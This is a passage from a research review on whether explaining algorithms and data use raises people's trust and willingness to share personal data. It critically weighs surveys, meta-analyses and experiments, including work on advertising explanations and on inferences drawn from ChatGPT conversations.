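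Surveys of privacy concern, like surveys of trust, have difficulty establishing causal order. *Disentangling the paradox of the privacy paradox on social media* (2026) reports a survey of 1,398 American adults who use social media. People who were more concerned did more to manage their privacy with respect to both other users and institutions. Worry may have led them to change their settings, or changing their settings may have shown them how many parties could receive their data and made them worry.

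### Whether concerned people share less

If control makes people share more by reducing their privacy concern, people who are more concerned should share less. The evidence is mixed, and the relationship is small at best. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) pooled 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. People who were more concerned about privacy were less likely to use online services and share information, and more likely to take protective measures. Concern did not predict whether they used social network sites.

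A later meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion. They said it confirmed the "privacy paradox", the idea that people's stated concerns do not match what they disclose. In *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, Dienlin and Sun (2021) objected that Yu and colleagues had treated a failure to find a significant effect as proof that none exists. Yu and colleagues had also looked only at the direct effect of concern on disclosure, although concern could well affect disclosure by changing what people intend to share. When Dienlin and Sun reran the analysis from the published correlations, they found errors in the statistics that Yu and colleagues had used to choose between models.

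Dienlin and Sun suggested a better test. Researchers should first decide which correlations are too small to matter, for instance those between -0.05 and 0.05, and then see where the 95 per cent interval falls:

- For Baruh and colleagues the interval for concern and sharing runs from -0.18 to -0.07, entirely below that range. Concerned people do share less, but even -0.18 amounts to only about 3 per cent of the variation in sharing.
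- For Yu and colleagues it runs from about -0.12 to -0.01. It partly overlaps the range, so the data cannot decide between a small negative relationship and none worth mentioning. They do exclude a positive relationship of any importance.

In the same data, disclosure had a correlation of -0.165 with perceived risk, which is what people believe could go wrong rather than how worried they feel. An explanation that corrects a mistaken belief about risk may therefore affect disclosure more than one that only eases worry. This is still a guess, because Dienlin and Sun point out that the underlying studies mostly relied on self-reports collected on one occasion.

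*Privacy calculus, privacy paradox, and context collapse* (Masur and Ranzini, 2025) reports close replications of three influential studies of how people share personal information on social media. Only 32.5 per cent of the original effects replicated exactly, although 67.5 per cent were statistically significant and in the original direction. The best-known effect, that people with more privacy concern disclose less about themselves, was reversed.

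People who share a lot have more to worry about, so disclosure could be causing the concern. Social media and their users have also changed since the original studies appeared between 2010 and 2015. Or the relationship between concern and disclosure may never have been robust. Masur and Ranzini ran a specification curve analysis, which repeats a calculation under many defensible choices of measures and statistical controls, and found that the strength of the relationship depended on those choices. Researchers cannot reliably reproduce even the direction of the effect, so a company can't count on collecting more data by calming its users' worries.

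Some of the disagreement may come from what researchers count as disclosure. *Understanding the Strategic Consequences of Customer Privacy Concerns* (Okazaki, Eisend and colleagues, 2020) combined 1,103 effects from 304 papers on retail customers. Its "disclosure" category includes both intended and actual disclosure, so a customer who says they would give a shop their birth date counts the same as one who types it in. Its "trust" category likewise includes both customers' trust and how trustworthy they think the seller is.

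Trust is more consistently associated with sharing than privacy concern is. *Taking Stock of Social Media Privacy*, a preprint, pools 79 studies from 2016 to 2025 with 51,086 respondents. Trusting users were the most likely to use social networks and disclose information about themselves. Users who felt in control or were concerned about privacy were more likely to take targeted privacy measures.

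This finding supports the last step of the claim, from trust to sharing, more than the idea that control starts the sequence. A person who feels in control of a social network may use that control to hide old photographs from colleagues. Causation may also run the other way, since people who have hidden their photographs have good reason to feel in control, and people who have posted for years without harm may trust the network as a result. Disclosure on social media is also partly disclosure to friends, so the finding may not apply to a sleep app, whose users may think of the company as the only recipient.

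### Concern about AI systems

Luu and Harrison's findings on AI systems are closer to the replication than to the older studies. In their summary, they write that such systems "invert the classic privacy calculus" and that "concerned users often keep sharing". An inversion would mean that more concerned people share more, but many concerned people could keep sharing even if they shared somewhat less than everyone else. In either case, people would not have to worry less to share more. Luu and Harrison infer that building trust in AI may require different measures.

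*The influence of privacy concern on AI adoption* (Thompson and Mullins, 2025), a meta-analysis, instead found a clear negative correlation of -0.32 between privacy concern and AI adoption. The studies it pooled agreed closely with one another. The sample was small, at 644, but the true correlation probably lies between about -0.25 and -0.39, which is stronger than any of the pooled correlations between concern and disclosure.

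Both results could be right, because adopting a system and sharing data with it are separate decisions. Privacy concerns may keep some people from installing a sleep app. Those who install it despite such concerns may still answer its question about depression, because the advice is of little use to them otherwise. A study of only the app's current users would leave out the people who chose not to install it because of privacy concerns, and could find that these concerns made no difference to sharing.

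## Experiments that explain how an algorithm works

Unlike a survey of current users, an experiment that randomly assigns who receives an explanation of a sleep app's algorithm can show whether the explanation leads people to share more data. Rosenberger, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025) came close to running this test in *The Impact of Transparency in AI Systems on Users' Data-Sharing Intentions*. In October 2023 they recruited 331 people online and showed them a mock-up of SleepOptima, a fictitious app that gives advice based on what users enter. They excluded 91 people who failed attention checks and analysed the other 240 people's answers.

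The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups. One group read that a human expert would work out the advice. The other two read that AI would do it, and were told either that people could follow its reasoning or that they could not. The transparent AI came with a picture of a decision tree, a branching chart of if-then rules, and the opaque AI came with a picture of a neural network. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to share 14 items of personal information, which ranged from demographic details to sexual activity.

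| Who or what gives the advice | Participants | How transparent it seemed (1 to 7) | Willingness to share (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 83 | 5.41 | 5.85 |
| Transparent AI | 81 | 5.19 | 5.82 |
| Opaque AI | 76 | 3.92 | 6.02 |

Participants noticed the difference in transparency but were no more willing to share data with the transparent AI. Their average willingness was 0.20 points lower for the transparent AI than for the opaque one (d of about -0.21), a gap that could be due to chance. The study was too small to detect a difference of this size reliably. The 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 0.5 points less willing to 0.1 points more, which does limit how much transparency could have helped.

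Average willingness was close to 6 in every group, so it had little room to rise. The app was also imaginary, so participants risked nothing by promising it their data, and people might be more careful with a real one.

A bigger limitation is that no participant received a sleep score or learned the reasons for one. Both AI groups read the same general account of how the system generates advice, so even the opaque group received a system explanation. The groups differed only in the picture and the statement about whether people could interpret the AI. The experiment therefore tests how people react when they read that an AI is transparent, and a decision explanation might have affected them differently.

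People with more general trust in AI were more willing to share data with it. For each extra point of trust, willingness was 0.45 points higher with the transparent AI and 0.20 points higher with the opaque one, but no higher with the human expert. Transparency may matter most to people who already trust AI, but the gap between the two AI figures is only about 1.8 standard errors by a rough calculation, so it could be due to chance. Rosenberger and colleagues measured trust after participants had read about the app, which may have influenced their answers. Privacy concern did not predict willingness to share in any group.

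### Detailed explanations and privacy concern

Querci, Barbarossa and colleagues (2022) got a more encouraging result with fuller explanations in *Explaining how algorithms work reduces consumers' concerns*. They ran four online experiments in the United States in 2021. Three of them concerned Top-Fit, a fictitious smart band that gives nutrition advice based on personal and clinical data. Participants read either a brief or a detailed explanation, in words and pictures, of how the band's algorithm turns these data into recommendations. The first experiment also had a group that read no explanation. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how worried they were about the data the band collected.

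| Experiment | People analysed | Comparison | Average concern | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 288 | None and detailed | 4.24 and 3.06 | -0.73 |
| 1a | As above | Brief and detailed | 4.05 and 3.06 | -0.65 |
| 1b | 266 | Brief and detailed | 4.91 and 4.00 | -0.53 |
| 2 | 193 | Brief and detailed | 4.12 and 3.55 | -0.34 |

The values of d are calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, assuming groups of equal size. The effects are large for a few paragraphs of text. The brief explanation had no reliable effect; concern was 4.05 after it and 4.24 with no explanation.

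In experiment 1b, Querci and colleagues also varied how much control participants had over their data. Some participants read that they could delete any of their data from the company's backups, and others read that the company might keep data they wanted to delete. Average concern was 3.87 with strong control and 4.98 with weak control. The detailed explanation reduced concern by 0.78 points with strong control and by 0.99 with weak control.

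The reduction in concern under weak control is worrying. These participants had just learned that the company might keep their clinical data against their wishes, and explaining the algorithm did not change that risk. The explanation may therefore have made their trust less well calibrated.

Experiment 2 examined why detailed explanations work. People who read one rated their own understanding of the algorithm 0.50 points higher, and each additional point was associated with 0.42 points less concern. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction of 0.21 points, somewhat more than a third of the total effect. The researchers did not test whether participants actually understood the algorithm. They also did not randomly assign how well people understood it, so people who were less concerned to begin with may have felt more at ease with the text.

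In the last experiment, 296 people read about a fictitious television service called TV-Stream and could click a button to subscribe. Querci and colleagues estimated that the detailed explanation increased subscriptions by making people feel they understood more, which lowered their concern. The estimate is 0.08 on a logarithmic scale, which means the odds of subscribing rose by about 8 per cent. If 50 people in 100 would have subscribed after the brief explanation, about 52 would do so after the detailed one. This estimate covers only the effect through understanding and concern, not the overall difference in subscriptions between the groups. Querci and colleagues treat the click as actual behaviour, but no one could watch TV-Stream or give it any data.

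### Why the two studies differ

The simplest explanation for the different results is that participants read different information. Querci and colleagues varied how much people learned about the algorithm, while Rosenberger and colleagues gave both AI groups the same general information and varied whether experts could follow the AI's reasoning. Someone who learns how a smart band turns blood results into a meal plan may see why it needs them, but reading that experts could follow the band's reasoning doesn't explain why it needs the results.

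The outcomes also differed, and a fall in concern may not increase sharing much. Even if the correlation of -0.18 to -0.07 that Baruh and colleagues found between concern and sharing is entirely causal, the largest reduction in concern in the Top-Fit experiments, 0.73 standard deviations, would increase sharing by only 0.05 to 0.13 standard deviations. Rosenberger and colleagues could easily have missed an increase of that size, so their results don't contradict a real reduction in concern.

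A statement that a company is transparent can affect trust even when people see no explanation. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked people to judge descriptions of AI companies that varied in five respects, including data quality and reliability. Transparency and benevolence had the largest effects on trust. This makes it less likely that participants in the SleepOptima study ignored the information about transparency. They may have trusted the transparent AI more but not wanted to tell it more, especially since most were already willing to share almost everything. A direct test would give people the detailed Top-Fit explanation and then ask them for the 14 items, preferably in a real app.

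### Surveys in three countries and a test with real investors

Experiments with fictitious products and online volunteers are a narrow basis for policy. *Explaining Algorithms* (Boulu-Reshef and Louafi, 2026) reports a large survey experiment with nationally representative samples of adults in France, Germany and Italy. Each person assessed six algorithmic systems, one each from finance, health, public services, employment, online commerce and digital media. Everyone read a neutral description of each system, and the experiment tested the effect of adding a non-technical explanation of how the system works.

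The explanations made people modestly more willing to let the systems make decisions. Most of the increase came from more favourable attitudes to the systems, and less came from changes in beliefs about them. This casts some doubt on the idea that explanations work mainly by informing people, because learning that a hiring system was more accurate or less intrusive than they had feared should have changed their beliefs more. However, attitudes and beliefs are hard to separate in a questionnaire, because a person who likes a system may also describe it as accurate.

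People remained concerned about privacy despite the explanations, whereas the explanations in the Top-Fit experiments reduced concern about data collection. This may be because the Top-Fit explanations described how one product used personal data. A general explanation of how a credit-scoring system works may leave people just as worried about where their bank records go.

People who are willing to delegate a decision in a survey may not be willing to do so with their own savings. Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices*, tested decision explanations on clients of a leading French robo-adviser, an online service whose algorithm recommends investments. The service calculates a score for how much risk a client should take and suggests a matching portfolio. The experiment randomly assigned clients to see either the standard screens or screens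 with charts of what had determined their risk score.

Clients who saw the charts neither accepted the recommendation more often nor used the platform more. Among desktop users who had already chosen a safer portfolio than the service recommended, those with the charts moved even further from the recommendation. That pattern disappeared when the researchers accounted for clients' experience with the platform, so it is weak evidence of a backlash. First-time users and people on phones accepted the recommended portfolio more often whether or not they saw the charts.

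Acceptance isn't the same as trust, because a client may trust the adviser's honesty and still want fewer shares. An explanation that helps the client realise they want fewer is useful. But the trial is evidence against the expectation that explaining a personal recommendation will make people follow it. It also has an advantage over the other experiments, because its participants were choosing what to do with real money.

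### When the decision is unwelcome

The robo-adviser's clients could ignore a recommendation they disliked, but people often have to live with an algorithm's decision. If explanations raise trust by helping people judge whether a procedure was fair, they should matter most to those who get a bad result. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested this in an online course where students graded one another's work and an algorithm calculated their final grades. Kizilcec had earlier been in a class where, according to WARC, a marketing information service, many complaints followed when the professor told students that an algorithm would correct for differences between the teaching assistants who marked their papers.

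Kizilcec's experiment compared three levels of transparency about grading. Students whose grade was lower than expected trusted the system less, unless they received an explanation of the algorithm. But too much information eroded the trust gained from the explanation. Students whose grades met their expectations trusted the system about equally at all three levels.

This pattern fits the fairness theory well, and unlike the Top-Fit participants, these students were judging a system that had graded them. But the study had only 103 students, according to WARC. Three equal groups would have about 34 students each, and only some of those would have had a disappointing grade. The result justifies testing whether explanations help disappointed people most, but the sample is too small to establish how much explanation is best.

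*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) applied the same theory to government. Its two scenarios were a refused visa, where officials have little discretion, and a suspicion of welfare fraud, where they have more. The experiment distinguished two forms of transparency, accessibility (outsiders can inspect the algorithm) and explainability (people can learn why it produced a result). Explainability made people see the decisions as more trustworthy, while accessibility had less effect.

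*A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2025) repeated the study in China. Explanations again raised trust, and raised it more where officials had greater discretion, but accessibility also mattered. FORRT's entry for *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Results from the two countries support explaining a refusal, but differ on whether opening the algorithm to inspection adds to trust.

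For the sleep app, these studies suggest that the company should take more care with explanations of bad scores than with explanations given at set-up. But the studies measured trust in a decision, and a person can accept that a visa refusal was fair without being willing to give the immigration office more data.

### How much to explain, and explanations without content

Querci and colleagues found that only the detailed explanation helped, while Kizilcec found that too much detail did harm. These findings need not conflict, because there is no common scale for the amount of explanation. The detailed explanation of the smart band might have counted as moderate for the grading system. Also, a student with a low grade can use extra details to argue with the result, whereas someone reading about an imaginary smart band has no result to dispute.

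The content of an explanation may also matter more than its amount of detail. In the first Top-Fit experiment, separate participants rated how detailed each version was from 1 to 7. The version with no explanation received 4.03, the brief explanation 5.20 and the detailed one 5.92. Concern barely changed between no explanation and the brief one, but fell by a full point between the brief and the detailed one, even though the difference in rated detail was smaller. Something in the additional text probably reassured people, so a company that only made its explanation longer might not get the same result.

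In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested whether explanations build trust only through their content. Using a prototype that recommended food, they compared real explanations with "placebic" ones, which sound like reasons but tell the user nothing. In a small laboratory study, users showed similar levels of trust with both. With so few participants, the study could have missed a considerable advantage for real explanations, so it is better evidence that empty explanations can build trust than that they work equally well.

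*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on a system that gives recommendations to people who use police services online. The second, with 1,005 participants, tested directive explanations, which tell people specifically what to do to get the result they want. The researchers concluded that explanations of any form strengthened trust and trust-related behaviour. They suggest that people may respond to a government's effort to explain itself, whatever the explanation contains.

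An empty explanation is poor evidence of a company's good faith because it contains no claim that anyone could refute. If such explanations still increase users' trust, a careless company can gain trust as easily as a careful one.

The brief Top-Fit explanation did not noticeably reduce concern, which is evidence against a general placebo effect. A token explanation may be enough to make people trust a recommendation but not to stop them worrying about their clinical data. Testing this would require comparing how empty, brief and detailed explanations affect both trust and privacy concern in the same experiment, and no experiment has done this.

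### Explanations that reveal a flaw

Explanations can also help people tell good systems from bad ones. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) studied explanations of training data, the examples a system learns from. These explanations described how developers had collected the data, whom it represented and what errors it contained. Unlike explanations of targeted advertisements, they were not about the reader's own data.

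Twenty-seven people, from beginners to machine-learning experts, read explanations of four systems and their training data. The explanations contained warning signs, such as small samples and an uneven mix of races and genders, for a system that recommended bail decisions and another that recognised facial expressions. The data were fairly balanced for a university admissions system and a speech recognition system. Median trust, on a scale from 6 to 42, was 31.0 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for those with warning signs. Fairness ratings, on a scale from 4 to 28, were also lower for the systems with warning signs, at 17.5 compared with 22.5. Participants found the explanations equally informative in both cases, and beginners reacted much as experts did.

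In interviews, 22 of the 27 participants said their trust depended on what the explanation contained. The other five trusted the systems more simply because an explanation existed, so an explanation with no useful content could also raise their trust. One participant said they would have trusted a system more without the explanation. They had assumed a clever algorithm prepared the data and were disappointed to learn that the developers had paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to do it.

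Anik and Bunt had no group without explanations, so they could not measure whether explanations raised or lowered trust overall. Also, the warning signs always appeared with the same two systems. People may distrust software that helps decide who gets bail more than software that recognises voices, whatever data it learned from. The interviews make it likely that the warning signs had an effect, but the 4.5-point gap may overstate it. A stronger experiment would show some people the bail system with balanced data and others the same system with flawed data.

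Even with the warning signs, median trust stayed slightly above 24, the middle of the scale. Participants may have thought the flaws were minor, or may have found it hard to rate a system harshly after reading a frank account of its flaws. In earlier interviews, a machine-learning expert advised against listing known problems, because people would complain even if the system was fair: "maybe it is not a good idea to have issues". A company that took this advice might gain trust, but its users would lack the information they need to decide whether the system deserves it.

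### From trust to willingness to disclose

None of the explanation experiments shows that people who come to trust a system more will then give it more data. *Do Perceived Benefits Compensate for low Provider Trustworthiness in Disclosure Decisions?* (Gieselmann, Hagedorn and Sassenberg, 2024) tested this step without explanations, by varying how trustworthy the provider appeared. Its 329 participants used a recipe recommendation system and were randomly assigned to a provider that seemed more or less trustworthy. They then chose which of 20 items of personal information they would be willing to share, as the study's advance plan specified (Gieselmann and Sassenberg, 2023, *Benefits & trustworthiness in disclosure decisions*).

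People were willing to share more with the more trustworthy provider. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a correlation from a survey. Participants had also just used the system, so they knew something about what they would get in return. But the experiment measured only willingness to share, and the description of the provider may have changed more than trust. Someone who reads that a company is unreliable may also dislike it or expect a greater risk of leaks.

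Participants who rated the recipes more highly were also willing to share more. Gieselmann and colleagues had expected the provider's trustworthiness to matter less to these people, but found that the two effects were independent. They conclude that high benefits do not compensate for low trustworthiness. But good recipes could still offset the loss in sharing, even though they don't make distrust matter less. Suppose a trustworthy provider gets three more items than an untrustworthy one, however good the recipes are, and each extra point for recipe quality adds one item. A person who rates the untrustworthy provider's recipes three points higher would then share as much with it as another person shares with the trustworthy one.

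The finding about benefits is weaker than the one about trustworthiness because the researchers measured people's opinions of the recipes and did not randomly vary the quality. The study also had fewer than the 368 participants planned, and detecting whether one effect depends on another usually takes more people than detecting either effect alone. A sleep company can more safely infer that a reputation for reliability can make people more willing to answer its questions. The study did not test whether an explanation can give the company that reputation, because the recipe users received no explanation of the algorithm as part of the comparison.

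## Experiments that show people which of their data were used

In other experiments, researchers tell people which of their data an algorithm used. Much of this research concerns advertising, where platforms such as Facebook let users click on an ad to find out why they are seeing it. *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019) reports six studies of how people react to such explanations.

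They began with everyday norms about how information flows. Someone trying to lose weight may tell two friends separately and still mind if one tells the other. That person may also mind if a friend guesses, even correctly. The friend learns the same fact in each case, so the objection must be to how the friend learned it. The retailer Target caused this kind of controversy when it correctly inferred from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant and sent her pregnancy-related coupons. Her family did not know about the pregnancy.

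Kim and colleagues examined whether people apply similar norms online. They compiled 30 ways advertisers can use personal data and asked 149 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that Facebook should choose advertisements on each basis. Factor analysis, which groups items that people rate alike, sorted 23 of the practices into four groups. People were more accepting when Facebook used their activity on Facebook (4.58 on average) than when it used their activity on other sites (3.05). They also preferred it to use facts they had stated (4.08) rather than facts it had inferred (3.11).

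Some items differed only in whether users had stated them or Facebook had inferred them. For example, the list included both the sexual orientation users had put on their profiles and the orientation Facebook had worked out from their behaviour. Differences in how sensitive the facts are therefore can't fully explain the second contrast. But the middle of the scale is 4, so people were close to neutral even about the practices they preferred, and "acceptable" in these studies means little more than "less objectionable".

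### One advertisement, several explanations

In the second study, 449 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk browsed a list of films and then saw an advertisement for a fictitious bookshop. One group received no explanation for the advertisement. Another read that it was based on their clicks within the survey site, and a third read that it was based on their clicks on a third-party site. The third group had left the survey site to look at the films, so the explanation matched their experience. Everyone saw the same advertisement and then rated their interest in visiting the shop and buying from it.

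The third study tested the other contrast, between stated and inferred information. Its 348 participants filled in a short shopper profile with facts such as their age and education, and later saw an advertisement for an online art gallery. Some saw no message beside it, and the others saw one that attributed the advertisement either to information they had stated or to information "we inferred about you".

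| Advertisement | Source of data in the message | Interest (1 to 7) | d, compared with no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshop | No message | 3.87 | |
| Bookshop | Clicks on the same site | 3.56 | -0.18 |
| Bookshop | Clicks on another site | 2.83 | -0.60 |
| Art gallery | No message | 2.96 | |
| Art gallery | Facts the person stated | 3.10 | 0.08 |
| Art gallery | Facts the company inferred | 2.52 | -0.30 |

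These values of d come from the published averages and standard deviations. People were less interested when a message disclosed either objectionable source than when they saw no message, while disclosing either acceptable source made no reliable difference. For the same-site message, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.7 points less interest than no message to 0.1 points more, so any benefit was tiny. The gallery experiment's results are compatible with a larger benefit, of up to about 0.6 points.

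People who received no explanation responded much like those who learned of an acceptable practice. They may have assumed that the practice was acceptable, like the users who were too trusting of the 100 services at first. Or they may not have thought about their data until a message reminded them. The same-site message is evidence against the second possibility. It also reminded people that someone had recorded their clicks, but it did much less harm than the cross-site message, so what people learned seems to have mattered more than the reminder.

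Kim and colleagues think that bad news works by making people care more about privacy relative to personalisation. The evidence for this step is weaker. Participants answered on a single scale with privacy at one end and personalisation at the other, so they could not say that both mattered to them. The paper also reports identical estimates and intervals for this indirect effect in its second and fourth studies. These studies had different participants and designs, so at least one set of figures is probably a copying error.

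### When an explanation helped

The fourth study used real advertisements. Kim and colleagues recruited 462 Facebook users and analysed data from the 414 who followed the instructions. Participants first rated their trust in Facebook, then opened the first advertisement in their feed and read Facebook's explanation of it. The advertisement gained a point for each acceptable source of data that participants found in the explanation and lost a point for each unacceptable one, so scores could range from -2 to 2.

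Each extra point was associated with 0.31 points more interest in the advertiser, on a seven-point scale, but the size of the increase depended on trust in Facebook. By the paper's estimates, it would be about 0.4 points for someone who rated their trust at 5 out of 7, and roughly zero for someone who rated it at 2. The relationship became statistically reliable at a trust rating of 3.56, which is below the middle of the scale, so users did not need to trust Facebook much for the source of the data to matter.

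Every participant in this study read an explanation, so it can't show that explaining an acceptable practice is better than saying nothing. The researchers also didn't decide who saw which advertisement, so the advertisements based on what people do on Facebook may simply have been for things they liked more.

Two field experiments in 2017 did include a group without an explanation. Kim and colleagues worked for two weeks with a company whose websites let members of loyalty programmes exchange points for goods. A sidebar on each site suggested products based on the user's behaviour. Some randomly chosen users saw it titled "Recommended", while others saw a title that explained where the suggestions came from.

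| | First site (9,079 users) | Second site (1,862 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory title | "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" | "Recommended based on what you've shared with us" |
| Clicking on suggestions, plain and explanatory title | 0.09 and 0.10 | 0.08 and 0.12 |
| Seconds spent on suggested products | 6.35 and 8.52 | 5.98 and 8.31 |
| Revenue from suggested products | 0.16 and 0.22 | 0.17 and 0.11 |

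When the title explained the suggestions, users on both sites clicked more and looked for longer. They spent more money on the first site and less on the second, though the drop could easily be due to chance. The rise is also uncertain. It was only just statistically significant, and the test appears to treat about 279,000 records as its sample, although the researchers assigned only 9,079 users to the two titles. If the test counted one person's repeated visits as separate evidence, it made the result look stronger than it was.

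Kim and colleagues attribute the extra clicks to members' trust in loyalty sites, but they did not vary that trust or measure it among these users, and they accept that other explanations are possible. They relied on a separate online test in which people rated their trust in a company they had recently bought from. Trust was high in both groups, averaging 5.99 out of 7 among people who had joined the company's loyalty programme and 5.34 among those who had not. Users may have clicked more because the explanatory titles also indicated that the suggestions were personal to them, which "Recommended" alone did not. A third group with the title "Recommended for you" would have helped to settle this.

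### Trust before explanation

If this account is right, explaining data use hurts a company when it reveals a data flow that breaks a norm, and helps mainly when the practice is acceptable and users already trust the platform. That would count against the claim that explanation creates trust, because trust has to come first, as Felzmann and colleagues expected.

A user who reads accurate explanations for a year may still come to trust the company and respond better to later ones. Kim and colleagues leave open how transparency affects people's overall view of a firm, and their field experiments were too short to find out.

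The results also give companies with objectionable practices a reason not to disclose them. The bookshop attracted more interest when people did not know that it had used their clicks on another site. A company could instead try to offset an unwelcome disclosure by making users feel more in control of their data. Kim and colleagues suggest testing this, but they recognise that a feeling of control without real power could mislead people. They also worry that users who find an explanation reassuring may become less careful about what they disclose.

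None of the six studies measured whether an explanation changed anyone's trust. The first covered which practices people accepted, the fourth measured trust in Facebook only beforehand, and the other four recorded interest or clicks. People may click on an advertisement for running shoes because they need shoes, whatever they think of the platform, or ignore one for an art gallery even though they trust the platform completely. In the second and third studies, people rated their interest in the advertiser, but the message could equally have changed their opinion of whoever had collected the data. A drop in interest suggests that people disliked something they read, but it doesn't show whether they lost trust in anyone, or in whom.

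Clicks on the first loyalty site provide some evidence about disclosure, because each one gave the site more data. Users clicked slightly more after reading in the title that their clicks there determined what the site recommended, although this could have made them more guarded. But they may not have thought of a click as handing over information, and most people would find it easier to reveal an interest in a toaster than a history of depression.

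### Later research on advertising

One later experiment seems to contradict these results, because telling people nothing did harm. Verenkotte and Spann (2023), in *Why am I seeing this?*, tested personalised advertisements on 400 people online. When people found an advertisement more personalised, it seemed more relevant, which made them more inclined to click on it, but it also seemed to intrude more on their privacy, which made them less inclined. The sense of intrusion put people off clicking more strongly when the advertisement came with no information about how the company had used their data.

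The two findings are compatible if people interpret a missing explanation differently in different settings. An advertisement for a bookshop gives people little reason to wonder what the company knows about them. When an advertisement seems too personal, people may imagine something worse than the truth, and an explanation then corrects their guess. If so, explanations should help most with highly personal advertisements based on ordinary data. However, Verenkotte and Spann measured intentions to click, and how intrusive an advertisement seems depends partly on who sees it.

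Lee, Moon and Song (2024) tested privacy policies and disclosures about behavioural advertising, which targets people according to what they do online. They measured trust, perceived invasion of privacy and the effectiveness of the advertising. *Personalized Ads* (2025), a summary from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, reports that transparency did not necessarily build trust. Some participants appreciated detailed policies, but many became more resistant to personalised advertisements once they understood how much they were tracked. Kim and colleagues would predict this resistance if the tracking broke people's norms.

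The summary gives no effect sizes, and it quotes a passage from the original paper that is more favourable to disclosure. Lee, Moon and Song recommend there that policymakers encourage websites to disclose their privacy policies, partly to make advertising more effective. Disclosure could help on average and still provoke a backlash among some participants. The summary's negative main finding is therefore weak evidence that disclosure lowers trust overall.

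### Telling social media users where their data go

*Improving users' understanding of where and how their data is used* (2024), by the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, reports a randomised trial of whether clearer messages help people when they sign up to a platform. A nationally representative sample of adults used WeConnect, a simulated social media platform. One message drew more attention to which data the platform collected. Another explained who would receive the data and how they would use it. Some people who saw a message also had to choose who could have their age, gender and region, with a separate choice for each. A control group received neither a message nor a choice.

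| | Control group | Message only | Message and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on questions about data sharing | 73.4% | 74.7% | 77.9% |
| Felt in control of how their data are used | 55.4% | 57.6% | 70.1% |

The messages alone had little effect on either measure. Scores in the control group were already high, which left little room for improvement, but the share of people who felt in control could have risen much more than it did. Both measures improved more when people had to make choices. Ofcom suggests that the extra clicks slowed people down enough to take in what they were reading.

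Choosing also put some people off. In the groups with choices, 22.0 per cent dropped out, compared with 17.3 per cent in the others. If the least attentive people left, the average score would have risen without anyone learning more. But that cannot plausibly explain the whole gain, because the extra people who left would have had to score about zero. The dropouts matter more for a company, because someone who abandons a sign-up form shares no data. People might put up with more questions on a real platform, though, because they would have friends and content to join for.

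Among those who stayed, about 60 per cent shared their gender and region with the platform alone, and only about a quarter also shared them with its commercial partners. This repeats the same-site contrast, but here people were choosing settings rather than rating practices. One message told people that the platform would tailor their experience to other users of the same age, gender and location. After reading it, 84.3 per cent of those with a choice changed their setting for sharing their region at least once. This shows that people reconsidered, but because they could change the setting in either direction, it does not show that they became more private.

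### Seeing what a platform has inferred

In the art gallery experiment, the message about inference did not reveal what the company had inferred. *This is Transparency to Me* (Luria, 2022), a report for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, went further. Luria interviewed 30 social media users about what platforms should tell them, designed four mock-up reports from their answers, and discussed the designs with 16 of the users.

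Participants' reactions depended on what each mock-up showed. One said that a colourful summary of collected data would make them feel safer than on a platform without one. Another thought that a page of inferences about politics, work and family became "kind of spooky" as the guesses got more accurate, but still wanted to see it. Many called the inferences page the most useful so far, even though they disliked what it revealed. People also liked a page that showed which data went to partners and let users stop the transfer.

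These participants had helped to shape the reports and were looking at an imaginary platform, so they may have been more enthusiastic than real users would be. Luria presents the work as design research that does not test hypotheses. But it shows that someone can value an explanation and still object to the practice it describes, a difference that a single rating of trust would not capture.

AI assistants make the question more pressing because people tell them so much. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that infers things about people from their exported ChatGPT conversations. From a request for help with a sick-leave email, for example, it might infer that the writer feels under pressure at work. Eighteen regular users explored what the tool had inferred about them, and each then rated about 12 inferences. They had picked half of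 these themselves, and the tool had flagged the other half as especially sensitive.

The 18 participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort across 215 inferences was 3.97 out of 5, although 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one. They reacted worst to inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. Comfort averaged 1.74 for these 23 inferences, compared with 3.17 for 12 that were intrusive but expected. One participant, reminded of a difficult period of caregiving and study, was startled by how much she had told OpenAI. Warning people beforehand about what an assistant can infer might soften such reactions, but the study did not test this.

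Comfort also depended on who would use the inference, averaging 3.75 for the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. This qualifies the finding that people dislike inferences. Facebook users were judging inferences made for advertising, while ChatGPT users could see some benefit in inferences that improved the platform's answers. But the questions always paired a recipient with a purpose, so Monteiro and colleagues can't separate the effect of who receives an inference from the effect of how it is used. Their participants were also volunteers, mostly daily users of AI, and the inferences came from the researchers' tool, not ChatGPT's own records.

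Errors were also a problem, with 22 of the 215 inferences both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, the participant had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool treated a detail from it as a fact about them. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) found similar complaints among users of AI companions. One user often confided in the AI and objected when it concluded from this that they wanted a listener. Another objected when it treated them as introverted in every situation. They wanted to be able to correct such impressions, but did not object to the AI forming impressions of them.

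### What visible inferences do to trust

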